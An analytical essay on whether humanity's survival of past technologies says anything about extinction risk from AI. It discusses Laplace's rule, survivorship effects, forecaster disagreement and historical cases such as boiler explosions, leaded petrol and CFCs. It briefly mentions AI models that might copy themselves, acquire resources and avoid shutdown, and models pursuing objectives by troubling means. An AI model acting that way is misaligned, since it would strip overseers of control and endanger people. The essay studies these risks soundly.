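In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) expects AI to bring familiar kinds of disaster. He warns of the next 9/11, the next global financial crisis, the next pandemic and perhaps the next world war. He thinks readers can disregard some of the AI researchers who say that AI could kill everyone, but he is alarmed by recent evidence of what the companies' models will do to achieve an objective. A month earlier, Ferguson (2026) had written in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* that no previous innovation, from fire to the internet, had the potential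 to replace humans altogether. The two views are compatible, since an unprecedented technology could still do much of its harm in familiar ways.

Familiar disasters vary enormously in size. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people. Covid-19 killed perhaps 15 to 30 million, or 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of humanity, and the Second World War killed about 3 per cent. The Black Death killed between 30 and 50 per cent of Europeans. If Europe then had about 80 million of the world's 400 million people, the European deaths alone were 6 to 10 per cent of humanity. An AI that only helped someone start a pandemic could therefore, in the worst case, cause a global catastrophe of a familiar kind. Ferguson's list is useful for this reason, but it does not show how much more likely AI makes each kind of disaster.

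The table compares the main historical cases with the threshold of ten million deaths proposed in 2008 and the higher threshold of a tenth of humanity. Most of the death tolls are uncertain, and none measures the technology's contribution alone. Only the collapse in the Americas probably meets the higher threshold, and no case was an existential catastrophe for humanity as a whole.

| Case | Toll | Share of humanity | Ten million deaths? | A tenth of humanity? | Main causes besides the technology |
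|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early farming | Poorer health; no count of deaths | Unknown | Unknown | No evidence of it | Few; the harm came from diet, crowding and animals |
| Ocean-going ships: the Americas, 1492–1600 | About 55 million, disputed | About 11%, possibly 5–22% | Very probably | Probably | Disease, conquest, forced labour |
| Ocean-going ships: Atlantic slave trade | About 1.8 million at sea, many more on land | Under 1% at sea | Possibly, with deaths on land | No | Slavery |
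| British industry, 1800–1840 | Stagnant wages, unhealthy towns | – | No | No | Population growth, poor sanitation |
| River steamers: the Congo, 1885–1908 | Up to 10 million, very uncertain | Up to about 0.6% | Possibly | No | Colonial rule, disease |
| Railways: famines in India, 1876–1902 | 12–29 million | About 1–2% | Yes | No | Drought, colonial policy |
| Railways: First World War | 15–20 million | About 1% | Yes | No | Political decisions, other weapons |
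| Fossil fuel air pollution | About 5 million a year | About 0.06% a year | Yes, over two years | Not so far | Weak regulation |
| Climate change | Still growing | Unknown | Unknown | Not so far | Energy policy, land clearance |
| Atomic bombs, 1945 | 110,000–210,000 | Under 0.01% | No | No | Decisions in wartime |
| Nuclear false alarms | None | 0% | No | No | Human error, launch policies |

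## What survival so far says about the next technology

Humanity has survived every technology so far, but estimates of extinction risk from AI based on that record depend mostly on assumptions. The argument that humanity will probably survive AI because it survived earlier technologies starts from an undisputed fact and needs no theory of how AI works. Trajtenberg (2017), in *AI as the next GPT* (general-purpose technology), makes a milder version of the argument about jobs, but he treats the record only as a benchmark and cites Mokyr's warning that enthusiasts have been wrong about as often as pessimists.

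### Laplace's rule

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its record alone. If the event happened in $s$ of $n$ past cases, the rule gives it a chance of $(s+1)/(n+2)$ in the next case. For an event that has never happened, the chance is $1/(n+2)$.

The rule depends on what someone believes before seeing any cases, which statisticians call a prior. Let $p$ be the chance of disaster in each case, and suppose that every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start. The chance of getting through $n$ cases safely is $(1-p)^n$, so each safe case shifts belief towards lower values of $p$. The chance of disaster in the next case is the average of $p$, weighted by these updated beliefs:

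$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

The table applies the rule to four reference classes. The last column uses a different prior, which favours low values of $p$ and has a mean of 1 per cent. With this prior, the formula becomes $1/(n+100)$.

| Reference class | Cases without extinction | Laplace's rule | Prior averaging 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
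| Technologies unlike any earlier one | 0 | 1/2 | 1% |
| Economic revolutions | 2 | 1/4 | 1% |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 1/26, about 4% | 0.8% |
| American patents | More than 12 million | About 1 in 12 million | About 1 in 12 million |

Laplace's rule gives estimates from one in two to one in 12 million, though every row uses the same fact, that humanity is still here. The one in two in the top row is just the prior, because that row has no cases to count, so it isn't evidence for the view that AI has no precedent. Even with 24 cases, changing the prior can cut the estimate from about 4 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

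Laplace's prior is also far too pessimistic about the past. An early farmer who used it would have given the domestication of plants a one in two chance of ending humanity, and the domestication of animals a one in three chance. The chance of surviving all 24 technologies on the list would have been only 1 in 25. The same rule gives the next technology about a 4 per cent chance of ending humanity, but it gives a 49 per cent chance (24/49) that at least one of the next 24 will.

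Many of the cases, such as the wheel and writing, had no known way of killing everyone, so surviving them is no evidence about a technology that might. Someone who counted only technologies that could plausibly kill most of humanity might list nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. That gives 1/4 again, but both cases are less than a century old and still dangerous.

The estimate also depends on which outcome is counted. If ocean-going ships helped to cause a global catastrophe in the Americas, one of the 24 technologies has already led to one. The rule then gives a chance of 2/26, or about 8 per cent, that the next will too.

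Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. Taking history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds were far higher for someone who understood why the sun rises. Likewise, a good theory of what makes a technology deadly would be a better guide to the next one than a count of past technologies.

### The survivorship effect

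Another objection is that people could only have observed a record of survival, because a disaster that killed everyone would have left no one to count it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this survivorship effect makes risk estimates based on the past too low for events that can destroy all observers.

Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. It assumes 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50 per cent chance of such an eruption over a million years. Intelligent life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption. About 500 planets have no eruption, and of the 500 that do, only 50 keep their intelligent life. Scientists on the 550 planets that still have intelligent life would find traces of an eruption on just one planet in 11. Someone who estimated the chance of an eruption from those planets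 alone would put it at about 9 per cent, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

If $P$ is the chance of the disaster and $Q$ the chance of surviving it, the factor is

$$\frac{1-P+PQ}{Q}$$

which grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. For events certain to wipe out humanity, Ćirković and colleagues conclude, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They were writing mainly about natural hazards and thought that deep history was seldom much use for judging human-made ones. The effect is also much weaker for smaller disasters. A plague that killed a third of humanity would leave plenty of historians, so survivorship cannot explain why the record contains so few technological catastrophes of that size.

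Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further than calling the effect weak and says it is "essentially irrelevant" to estimating risks. The calculation about the planets starts from a known chance of catastrophe and works out what survivors will find, whereas scientists on Earth know what they have found and want to estimate the chance.

To infer the risk from their own survival, observers have to consider how likely they were to survive at all. Suppose every eruption is fatal and life has already lasted 20 periods. About one planet in a million would get that far if the chance of an eruption were 50 per cent in each period, compared with about 82 per cent of planets if it were 1 per cent. Long survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower chance, even though survivors could only have observed that they survived.

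The same reasoning works when some eruptions are survivable. If $p$ is the chance of an eruption in each period and $q$ the chance of surviving one, the probability of $k$ eruptions in $n$ periods, none of them fatal, is

$$\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\times q^k$$

The last term does not contain $p$, so it does not affect which value of $p$ fits best. The best estimate is $k/n$, the frequency recorded in the rocks, just as it would be for someone counting heads in coin tosses.

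Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who watches Earth from a safe distance and would have seen humanity die out if it had. Jill can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, a human, knows the same history, and the only other thing he knows is that he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why that should change Jack's estimate.

Ordinary survivorship bias depends on how a researcher chooses cases. If she seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their lack of fatal heart attacks is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because she would have found such people anyway. If she chose ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reached 100, that would be impressive evidence for it. Neither case is exactly like humanity's, but on Thomas's analysis our long survival is informative, like that of the people chosen young.

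Philosophers still disagree about one of Thomas's premises, which concerns how to reason about chance events that affect how many observers will exist. Even so, the comparison between Jack and Jill is persuasive, and people who want to disregard the record of survival need to explain where the comparison fails. But even if Thomas is right, survival is evidence only about dangers that humanity has faced.

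A dispute about particle accelerators illustrates the difference. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether an accelerator might trigger a collapse of the vacuum that would destroy the Earth. They pointed out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years with far more energy than accelerators could produce. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this is not reassuring, since nobody would be here to report a collapse. They prefer a method that Max Tegmark and Bostrom devised to avoid this survivorship effect, which implies that such events typically take at least 2.5 billion years to happen. Thomas makes no correction for survivorship and gets at least 4.5 billion. Both results are reassuring about accelerators because similar collisions have happened naturally many times, but advanced AI has no such natural record.

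### A risk that changes with each invention

Laplace's rule also assumes that every technology carries the same risk. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. They have drawn a great many so far without a black one, which Bostrom attributes mostly to luck.

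Bostrom's best example is a variation on the atomic bomb. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and an electric current, without uranium or plutonium. Before physicists understood nuclear reactions, nobody could have known that making a bomb would be difficult.

Laplace's rule would suit random draws from a well-mixed urn, but inventors do not find technologies at random. They reach simple technologies before those that build on them, and later technologies have often released far more energy. The largest conventional bombs of the Second World War had the force of less than ten tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes, and a Soviet bomb tested in 1961 had the force of about 50 million tonnes.

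Suppose that the first 20 technologies on the list of 24 carried no risk of extinction and the last four carried 5 per cent each. Humanity would still have had an 81 per cent chance of surviving them all. Our survival is therefore almost as likely on this assumption as if no technology had ever been dangerous, so it is hardly evidence for one over the other, even though this assumption implies a substantial risk from the next technology.

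The idea that risk rises with each new technology is also an assumption. Vaccines, grain stores and early-warning satellites protect people from disasters that would have overwhelmed their ancestors, so the risk could instead fall. Bostrom's urn analogy explains how a long run of safe inventions could end with a "black ball", a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, but it is not evidence that such a technology exists.

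The survival of *Homo sapiens* does support a firm conclusion about natural dangers. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019), in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction*, took the species to be 200,000 years old. They assumed a constant yearly chance of extinction $\mu$ from causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. The chance of lasting this long is then

$$e^{-200{,}000\mu}$$

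If $\mu$ were 1 in 14,000 a year, this chance would be less than one in a million, so the risk of natural extinction is almost certainly lower than 1 in 14,000 a year. If $\mu$ were 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1 per cent a century, the chance would be one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors worried that the survivorship effect might undermine their estimate, so they tested several corrections, which Thomas argues were unnecessary.

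The bound does not cover new technology, because for nearly all of those 200,000 years nobody had a weapon more powerful than a bow. Records for modern dangers are much shorter. More than one country has had nuclear weapons since 1949, and Laplace's rule puts the risk of nuclear war at about 1.3 per cent a year (1/79) after 77 years without one. This figure also depends on the prior, but the record is too short to rule out a substantial risk.

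Comparing humans with other forms of life gives a gloomier picture. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, notes that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, roughly 1,500 times less, and already faces dangers of its own making. Klotz suggests that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it, and that even well-behaved AI would inherit this flaw. But horseshoe crabs are a group of many species, and Klotz chose groups that had lasted. Many other species without general intelligence have died out. The comparison shows that humans have not been around for long, but it can't be used to estimate a rate of extinction.

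### Sceptics and worried experts compare their reasons

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller study of why, conducted in April and May 2023.

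The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. They read background material, made forecasts and argued online for eight weeks. In video calls every two weeks, each tried to summarise the views of someone from the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median worried participant spent 31. For this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or an extreme collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion. The table gives the median forecasts.

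| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
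| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups agreed that very capable AI was likely this century, and their forecasts of severe harm over a thousand years were fairly close. They disagreed mainly about how soon AI could overpower humanity and whether it would have any reason to. Ten of the 22 thought that economic growth above 15 per cent would make catastrophe more likely and eight thought it would make it less likely, so faster growth would not have settled the disagreement.

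Argument changed participants' forecasts very little. Six of the worried participants lowered theirs, but three of them credited how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4. Only one mentioned a base rate, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

The two groups started from different parts of history. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

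The sceptics' 0.12 per cent cannot have come from the list of 24 technologies, because Laplace's rule gives a figure that low only after about 830 safe cases. The sceptics also had causal arguments, for instance that AI would need much better robots to kill everyone and that society would respond to early signs of danger, so the choice was not simply between base rates and theory.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the groups together. The best question asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance and the median worried participant 25 per cent. If it happened, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would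 rise to 1 per cent. But learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. The hacking incidents of 2026 are relevant to this question but do not by themselves answer it, because a model must have all three abilities.

The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it is not a survey of expert opinion. In addition, most evidence about forecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within two years. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), later appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

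In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to AI test results that later occurred. The experts also underestimated progress, so these results do not confirm their extinction forecasts. But the results are a good reason to be wary of assuming that AI's abilities will change slowly because most things do.

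### Base rates and causal arguments

A base rate is most useful when nothing else is known about the new case. Once someone has offered a specific reason to expect disaster, the total risk depends on how likely that reason is to be right:

$$\text{risk} = w r_1 + (1-w) r_0$$

Here $w$ is the chance that the argument is right, $r_1$ is the risk if it is, and $r_0$ is the risk if it is wrong, for which a base rate may be a reasonable guide. Suppose $r_0$ is 0.1 per cent and $r_1$ is 50 per cent. If $w$ is 1 per cent, the total risk is about 0.6 per cent. If $w$ is 10 per cent, the total is about 5.1 per cent, and reducing $r_0$ to zero would lower it only to 5 per cent. With these numbers, the base rate contributes more than half of the total risk only if $w$ is below about 0.2 per cent.

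The two groups' final forecasts fit the same formula if the sceptics put $w$ at about 0.04 per cent and the worried participants at about 40 per cent. Neither group calculated its forecasts this way, but the comparison suggests how confident a sceptic has to be that the argument fails. Such confidence can be justified, because anyone can invent a story in which a new technology kills everyone, and most such stories deserve a tiny $w$. A good causal argument for safety, such as a reliable way to detect and stop dangerous systems, would also reduce $r_1$.

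Humanity's survival is useful evidence about $r_0$, but we can learn almost nothing from it about $w$ if the argument is about AI agents that pursue their own goals, because no earlier technology tested that argument. Better historical evidence about $w$ is how often people were right when they predicted disaster from a new technology and gave specific reasons.

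## How far earlier dangers were foreseen and corrected

Some past warnings that a new technology would cause disaster were wrong, and others were right but changed nothing. People also managed to control some dangers that nobody had predicted.

### Importance and leverage

*How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018), a talk to people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, examined an argument that many of them had accepted. According to this argument, working on AI is a good way to improve the long-run future because our effect on future generations matters most, technology will probably make the distant future very different from the present, and AI is among the technologies likely to change it most.

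Garfinkel finds the premises fairly convincing but denies that the conclusion follows from them. The conclusion also depends on leverage, meaning how far people acting early can change, in a foreseeable direction, how a technology turns out in the long run. An Englishman in 1780 who knew how important industry would become would still have struggled to find anything he could do about it that would improve the world today. He would have needed a decision that could go either way and would have lasting effects, and he would have had to recognise which option was better.

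The last requirement is easy to underrate. Suppose someone can influence a decision with large and lasting effects but has only a 60 per cent chance of picking the better option. If a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, the expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be with perfect foresight (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). With a 50 per cent chance, the expected benefit is zero, however important the technology.

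In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel was asked what a well-meaning person could have done about the Industrial Revolution. He suggested spreading inventions faster or trying to influence which country took the lead, though Britain's lead faded within about two centuries. He thought a farmer in 10,000 BC would have had even less chance of making a difference. Farming seems to have encouraged hierarchy and slavery, but so slowly that hardly anyone could have noticed.

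Some early choices do last. The American Constitution still separates the powers of government after more than two centuries, and Confucianism has influenced Chinese society for more than two thousand years. Garfinkel's best technological example is the Windows operating system, which has lasted only decades. He also suspects that the framers of the Constitution would be horrified by how powerful the presidency has become. So a choice can last without having the effects its makers wanted.

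An Englishman of the 1780s had at least one chance to do lasting good. In 1787 twelve men in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade, and Parliament banned the trade twenty years later. Historians disagree about how soon it would have ended without their campaign. The campaign concerned how people used ships and labour, not the machines, so it is consistent with Garfinkel's claim that nobody could steer industrialisation. But people may be able to prevent a technology's worst uses even if they can't steer its development.

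Leverage is also less of a problem for people trying to prevent extinction, because the benefit lasts if they succeed, and they do not have to guess which laws or values will suit people in a thousand years. Garfinkel discussed extinction as an accident risk and found the published arguments for it inconclusive. He still thought AI safety was a more promising field than most, partly because so few people worked on it. He doubted that anyone would soon make irreversible decisions about AI, but in the interview he acknowledged that values written into software might be harder to change than ordinary institutions.

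### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw a dangerous technology years in advance and tried to do something about it. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises Katja Grace's investigation of his efforts. MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded to study the dangers of advanced AI, wanted to know whether Szilard's story held any lessons.

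In 1934 Szilard secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one atomic nucleus set off reactions that release more neutrons. He correctly predicted that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any existing bomb. But the patent did not keep the idea secret or interest the armed forces.

Leo Szilard had more success in keeping nuclear research secret after scientists discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms could split. He persuaded several colleagues to withhold sensitive results, but voluntary secrecy depended on every capable laboratory agreeing to it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused to suppress a paper on how many neutrons each split atom released, and its publication in 1939 prompted several governments to start weapons programmes.

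Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German programme somewhat, but that this may have mattered little because the programme was far behind for other reasons. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* says that the letter Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt in 1939 eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. Grace doubts this because the committee Roosevelt set up in response does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of American work, so the letter may not have been the main cause.

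In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless it had first refused published surrender terms. About 70 scientists signed the petition, but it never reached President Truman. Szilard had foreseen the danger in unusual detail eleven years earlier, but he had little control over what governments did with the weapon.

### Warnings that were right, wrong or ignored

Nobody has a complete list of past warnings, and people mostly remember the ones that were strikingly right or foolish. Counting famous predictions would be a poor way to estimate how often warnings prove right. Individual cases are still useful because they show which part of a prediction failed.

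In June 1863 a New Zealand newspaper published "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals ever had and that people were creating their own successors. He predicted that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs were to humans, and he recommended destroying every machine. In a 2024 column in the Taipei Times, Parmy Olson wrote that nobody in their right mind had ever worried about the steam engine going rogue and destroying civilisation, but Butler's worry came fairly close to that.

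It is hard to tell how serious he was. He imagined people gradually becoming more dependent on machines, rather than being attacked by them, and he gave no date. Machines have not supplanted people in the 160 years since, but this hardly tests his prediction, because machines have needed people to run them throughout.

The economist William Stanley Jevons made a much more precise argument in *The Coal Question* (1865). Britain had used 83.6 million tons of coal in 1861, and consumption was growing by about 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, a century later it would reach

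$$83.6 \times 1.035^{100} \approx 2{,}607 \text{ million tons a year}$$

In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons projected the growth of British coal consumption to show that it would have to stop. He thought expensive coal would then cost Britain its industrial lead. Growth did stop, and British coal output peaked in 1913 and was about 190 million tons in 1961. Jevons's arithmetic was sound, but he underestimated how people would respond to expensive coal and wrongly dismissed petroleum as a substitute. Britain also lost its lead partly for other reasons.

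Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) was more plainly wrong. It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Plant breeders had already developed the new varieties of wheat and rice that helped prevent this.

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 or 6 degrees Celsius. Modern estimates are mostly between 2.5 and 4 degrees, so his was close for a calculation done by hand. But he did not regard the warming as a danger. He expected the increase to take many centuries and thought a warmer climate would be pleasant.

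Leaded petrol is a clear case of people ignoring a correct warning. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Companies began selling petrol containing it in 1923, although doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers at a plant in New Jersey died after hallucinating and convulsing. At a government conference the next year, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the greater danger was to the public. He expected poisoning to develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before anyone noticed.

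A government committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no grounds for banning leaded petrol. It recommended further research as use increased, but for the next forty years scientists funded by the lead industry did most of that research. American regulators began to limit lead in petrol in the 1970s, and the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

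Henderson, unlike Ehrlich, could point to people the technology had already poisoned. Szilard had no such evidence in 1934, but he was also right. When no one has yet been harmed, a warning deserves more scrutiny, but it would be a mistake to dismiss it for that reason alone.

### Boiler explosions on the rivers

High-pressure steam engines were useful but obviously dangerous. The water in a high-pressure boiler is well above its normal boiling point, so if the boiler bursts, much of the water turns to steam almost at once and throws out metal and scalding vapour. Watt opposed high pressure. The Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick, who used it, later complained that Watt had said he deserved hanging for doing so. Watt was right about the danger, though the warning also suited his business, since he sold low-pressure engines.

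On 8 September 1803 the boiler of one of Trevithick's engines exploded at Greenwich, killing several men. In the historian Richard Hills's account of the cause, quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (Yodaiken, 2005), the boy trained to run the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped the engine without releasing the safety valve. Trevithick then fitted a second valve that the operator could not adjust and a lead plug that would melt if the boiler overheated.

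Other builders did not always follow his example. A British parliamentary committee examined the problem in 1817, after several fatal explosions. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) gives short accounts of explosions from the files of a British company that inspected and insured boilers.

In America the worst early accidents were on steamboats. The first deadly explosion, on the *Washington* in 1816, came nine years after Robert Fulton's first commercial steamboat. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, a panel in Philadelphia proposed sensible rules the next year, including regular tests and a locked second safety valve, but the state legislature ignored them. Alabama and several other states later passed laws, which had little effect because they applied only to travel within each state.

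In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, about $1,500 to investigate boiler explosions. This was the first private research the federal government had funded.

The investigators built a large iron boiler and a small glass one in which they could watch the water. When they injected water into a boiler of very hot steam, the pressure fell, contrary to a popular theory that boilers burst because water touched overheated metal and flashed into steam. They also showed that water didn't break down into explosive hydrogen. In a quarry, they blew up test boilers by raising the pressure gradually, which proved that a boiler could explode without a sudden surge. Meanwhile, another team measured how heat weakened iron and copper.

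The reports of 1836 and 1837 recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties for negligence. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House refused to act until April, when the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. Congress passed a law that year that required inspectors to have no financial interest in making boilers but did not specify what they should look for. The inspectors' only pay for the work was $5 per inspection from the boat owners, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent.

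A second US law, passed in 1852, was much stricter. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The law set a maximum pressure, required a safety valve in a locked case, and made engineers obtain licences. It also barred officials from issuing papers to any passenger steamboat that did not comply.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance passengers and crew travelled. The table shows averages of the paper's annual rates.

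| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 54 | 390 |
| 1831–1838 | 20 | 208 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

Travel was therefore becoming safer long before any effective law. Builders had replaced brittle cast-iron boiler heads with wrought iron, and new pumps kept the boiler supplied with water while a boat was at the dock, where most explosions happened. But the public still had good reason to be alarmed, because total deaths had risen. Travel grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, and the same figures imply that annual deaths rose from 30 to about 240. A reference article on the *Steamboat Act of 1852* gives a much higher count, more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the law passed.

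Langlois and his co-authors found no measurable effect of the 1838 law but a clear effect of the 1852 law. If the earlier trend had continued, 1853–60 would have had about 6.4 explosions per billion person-miles, nearly three times the actual rate. A supporter of the 1852 law wrote, in a letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the law's first seven months. He was not impartial, but the figures for 1853 show only about ten deaths from explosions on the western rivers.

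The law's exact effect is uncertain because the estimate relies on 36 annual observations and the new pumps were spreading at about the same time. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have mattered more than regulation. That seems doubtful for the first decade, because the Franklin Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report and few boatmen knew of it. In 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts.

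Regulators also made technical mistakes. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the failure of a patent safety device that the Treasury introduced and working engineers resisted.

### Insurers and the engineering code

The 1852 law did not prevent the deadliest explosion. In April 1865 the *Sultana* blew up near Memphis with more than 2,200 people on board, many times its legal limit. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* puts the death toll at more than 1,500, and other estimates exceed 1,800. The law also did not cover factories. Scientific American's 1869 article *Boiler Explosions* complained that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water, and that state inspections amounted to almost nothing.

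Private insurers filled part of the gap. Businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now HSB, in 1866. It inspected every boiler it insured. Unlike the inspectors of 1838, it lost money if it approved a bad one, so it had a reason to be thorough. But owners could avoid inspection by going without insurance. The company's records show that 170 explosions across the country killed 259 people in 1880, as quoted in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*.

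The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded in 1880. Over the next decade, more than 2,000 boilers exploded as factories ran them at higher pressures. The United States had about 100,000 boilers by 1890, so very roughly 0.2 per cent exploded each year. That meant about four explosions a week nationally, though the risk may have seemed tolerable to an individual owner.

In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, no state had a legal code for boilers at the time. Massachusetts soon adopted one, and in 1914 ASME produced a national code for building boilers and limiting their pressure. Some manufacturers fought it, and one engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The code became legally binding only as states and cities gradually wrote it into law.

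Boiler explosions are now extremely rare. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) attributes the high early rate to manufacturers building high-pressure boilers before anyone properly understood them, and to designers learning mainly from accidents for decades.

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Nancy Leveson compared software with early steam engines. Steam engines had improved faster than the boilers that supplied them, and people blamed operators for explosions that nobody could explain. Early safety devices worked less well than hoped because their designers did not know what caused the explosions. She thought programmers were likewise putting computers in charge of dangerous machinery before they had reliable ways to make the software safe. In 1995 Yodaiken also compared software with boilers from before safety equipment was introduced.

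The comparison with boilers applies fairly well to today's AI, which engineers can build without fully understanding. AI is more dangerous in one respect, because every copy of a program has the same flaw, whereas boilers usually failed one at a time. But a company can also correct in a day every copy it controls, while boiler inspectors had to visit each factory.

### Ozone and carbon dioxide

Governments acted much faster on the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The danger came from chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which Midgley had also helped to develop as a safe replacement for toxic and flammable refrigerants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that ultraviolet light would break CFCs apart high in the atmosphere. Each chlorine atom released could destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

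The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured serious damage to the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica, which was worse than the theory had predicted. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting CFCs. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

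Governments knew that carbon dioxide could warm the climate before they knew that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. The main difference between the two cases was economic. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could profit from selling substitutes. Fossil fuels powered nearly the whole economy, and for a long time the alternatives cost more.

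| Danger | First serious harm or warning | Effective control | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| American steamboat boilers | First deadly explosion, 1816 | Law of 1852 | 36 years |
| American factory boilers | Frequent explosions by the 1850s | Engineering code, 1914 | About 60 years |
| Leaded petrol | Workers' deaths, 1924 | American limits, 1970s | About 50 years |
| CFCs | Scientific warning, 1974 | Treaty of 1987 | 13 years |
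| Carbon dioxide | Arrhenius's estimate, 1896 | None sufficient so far | 130 years and counting |

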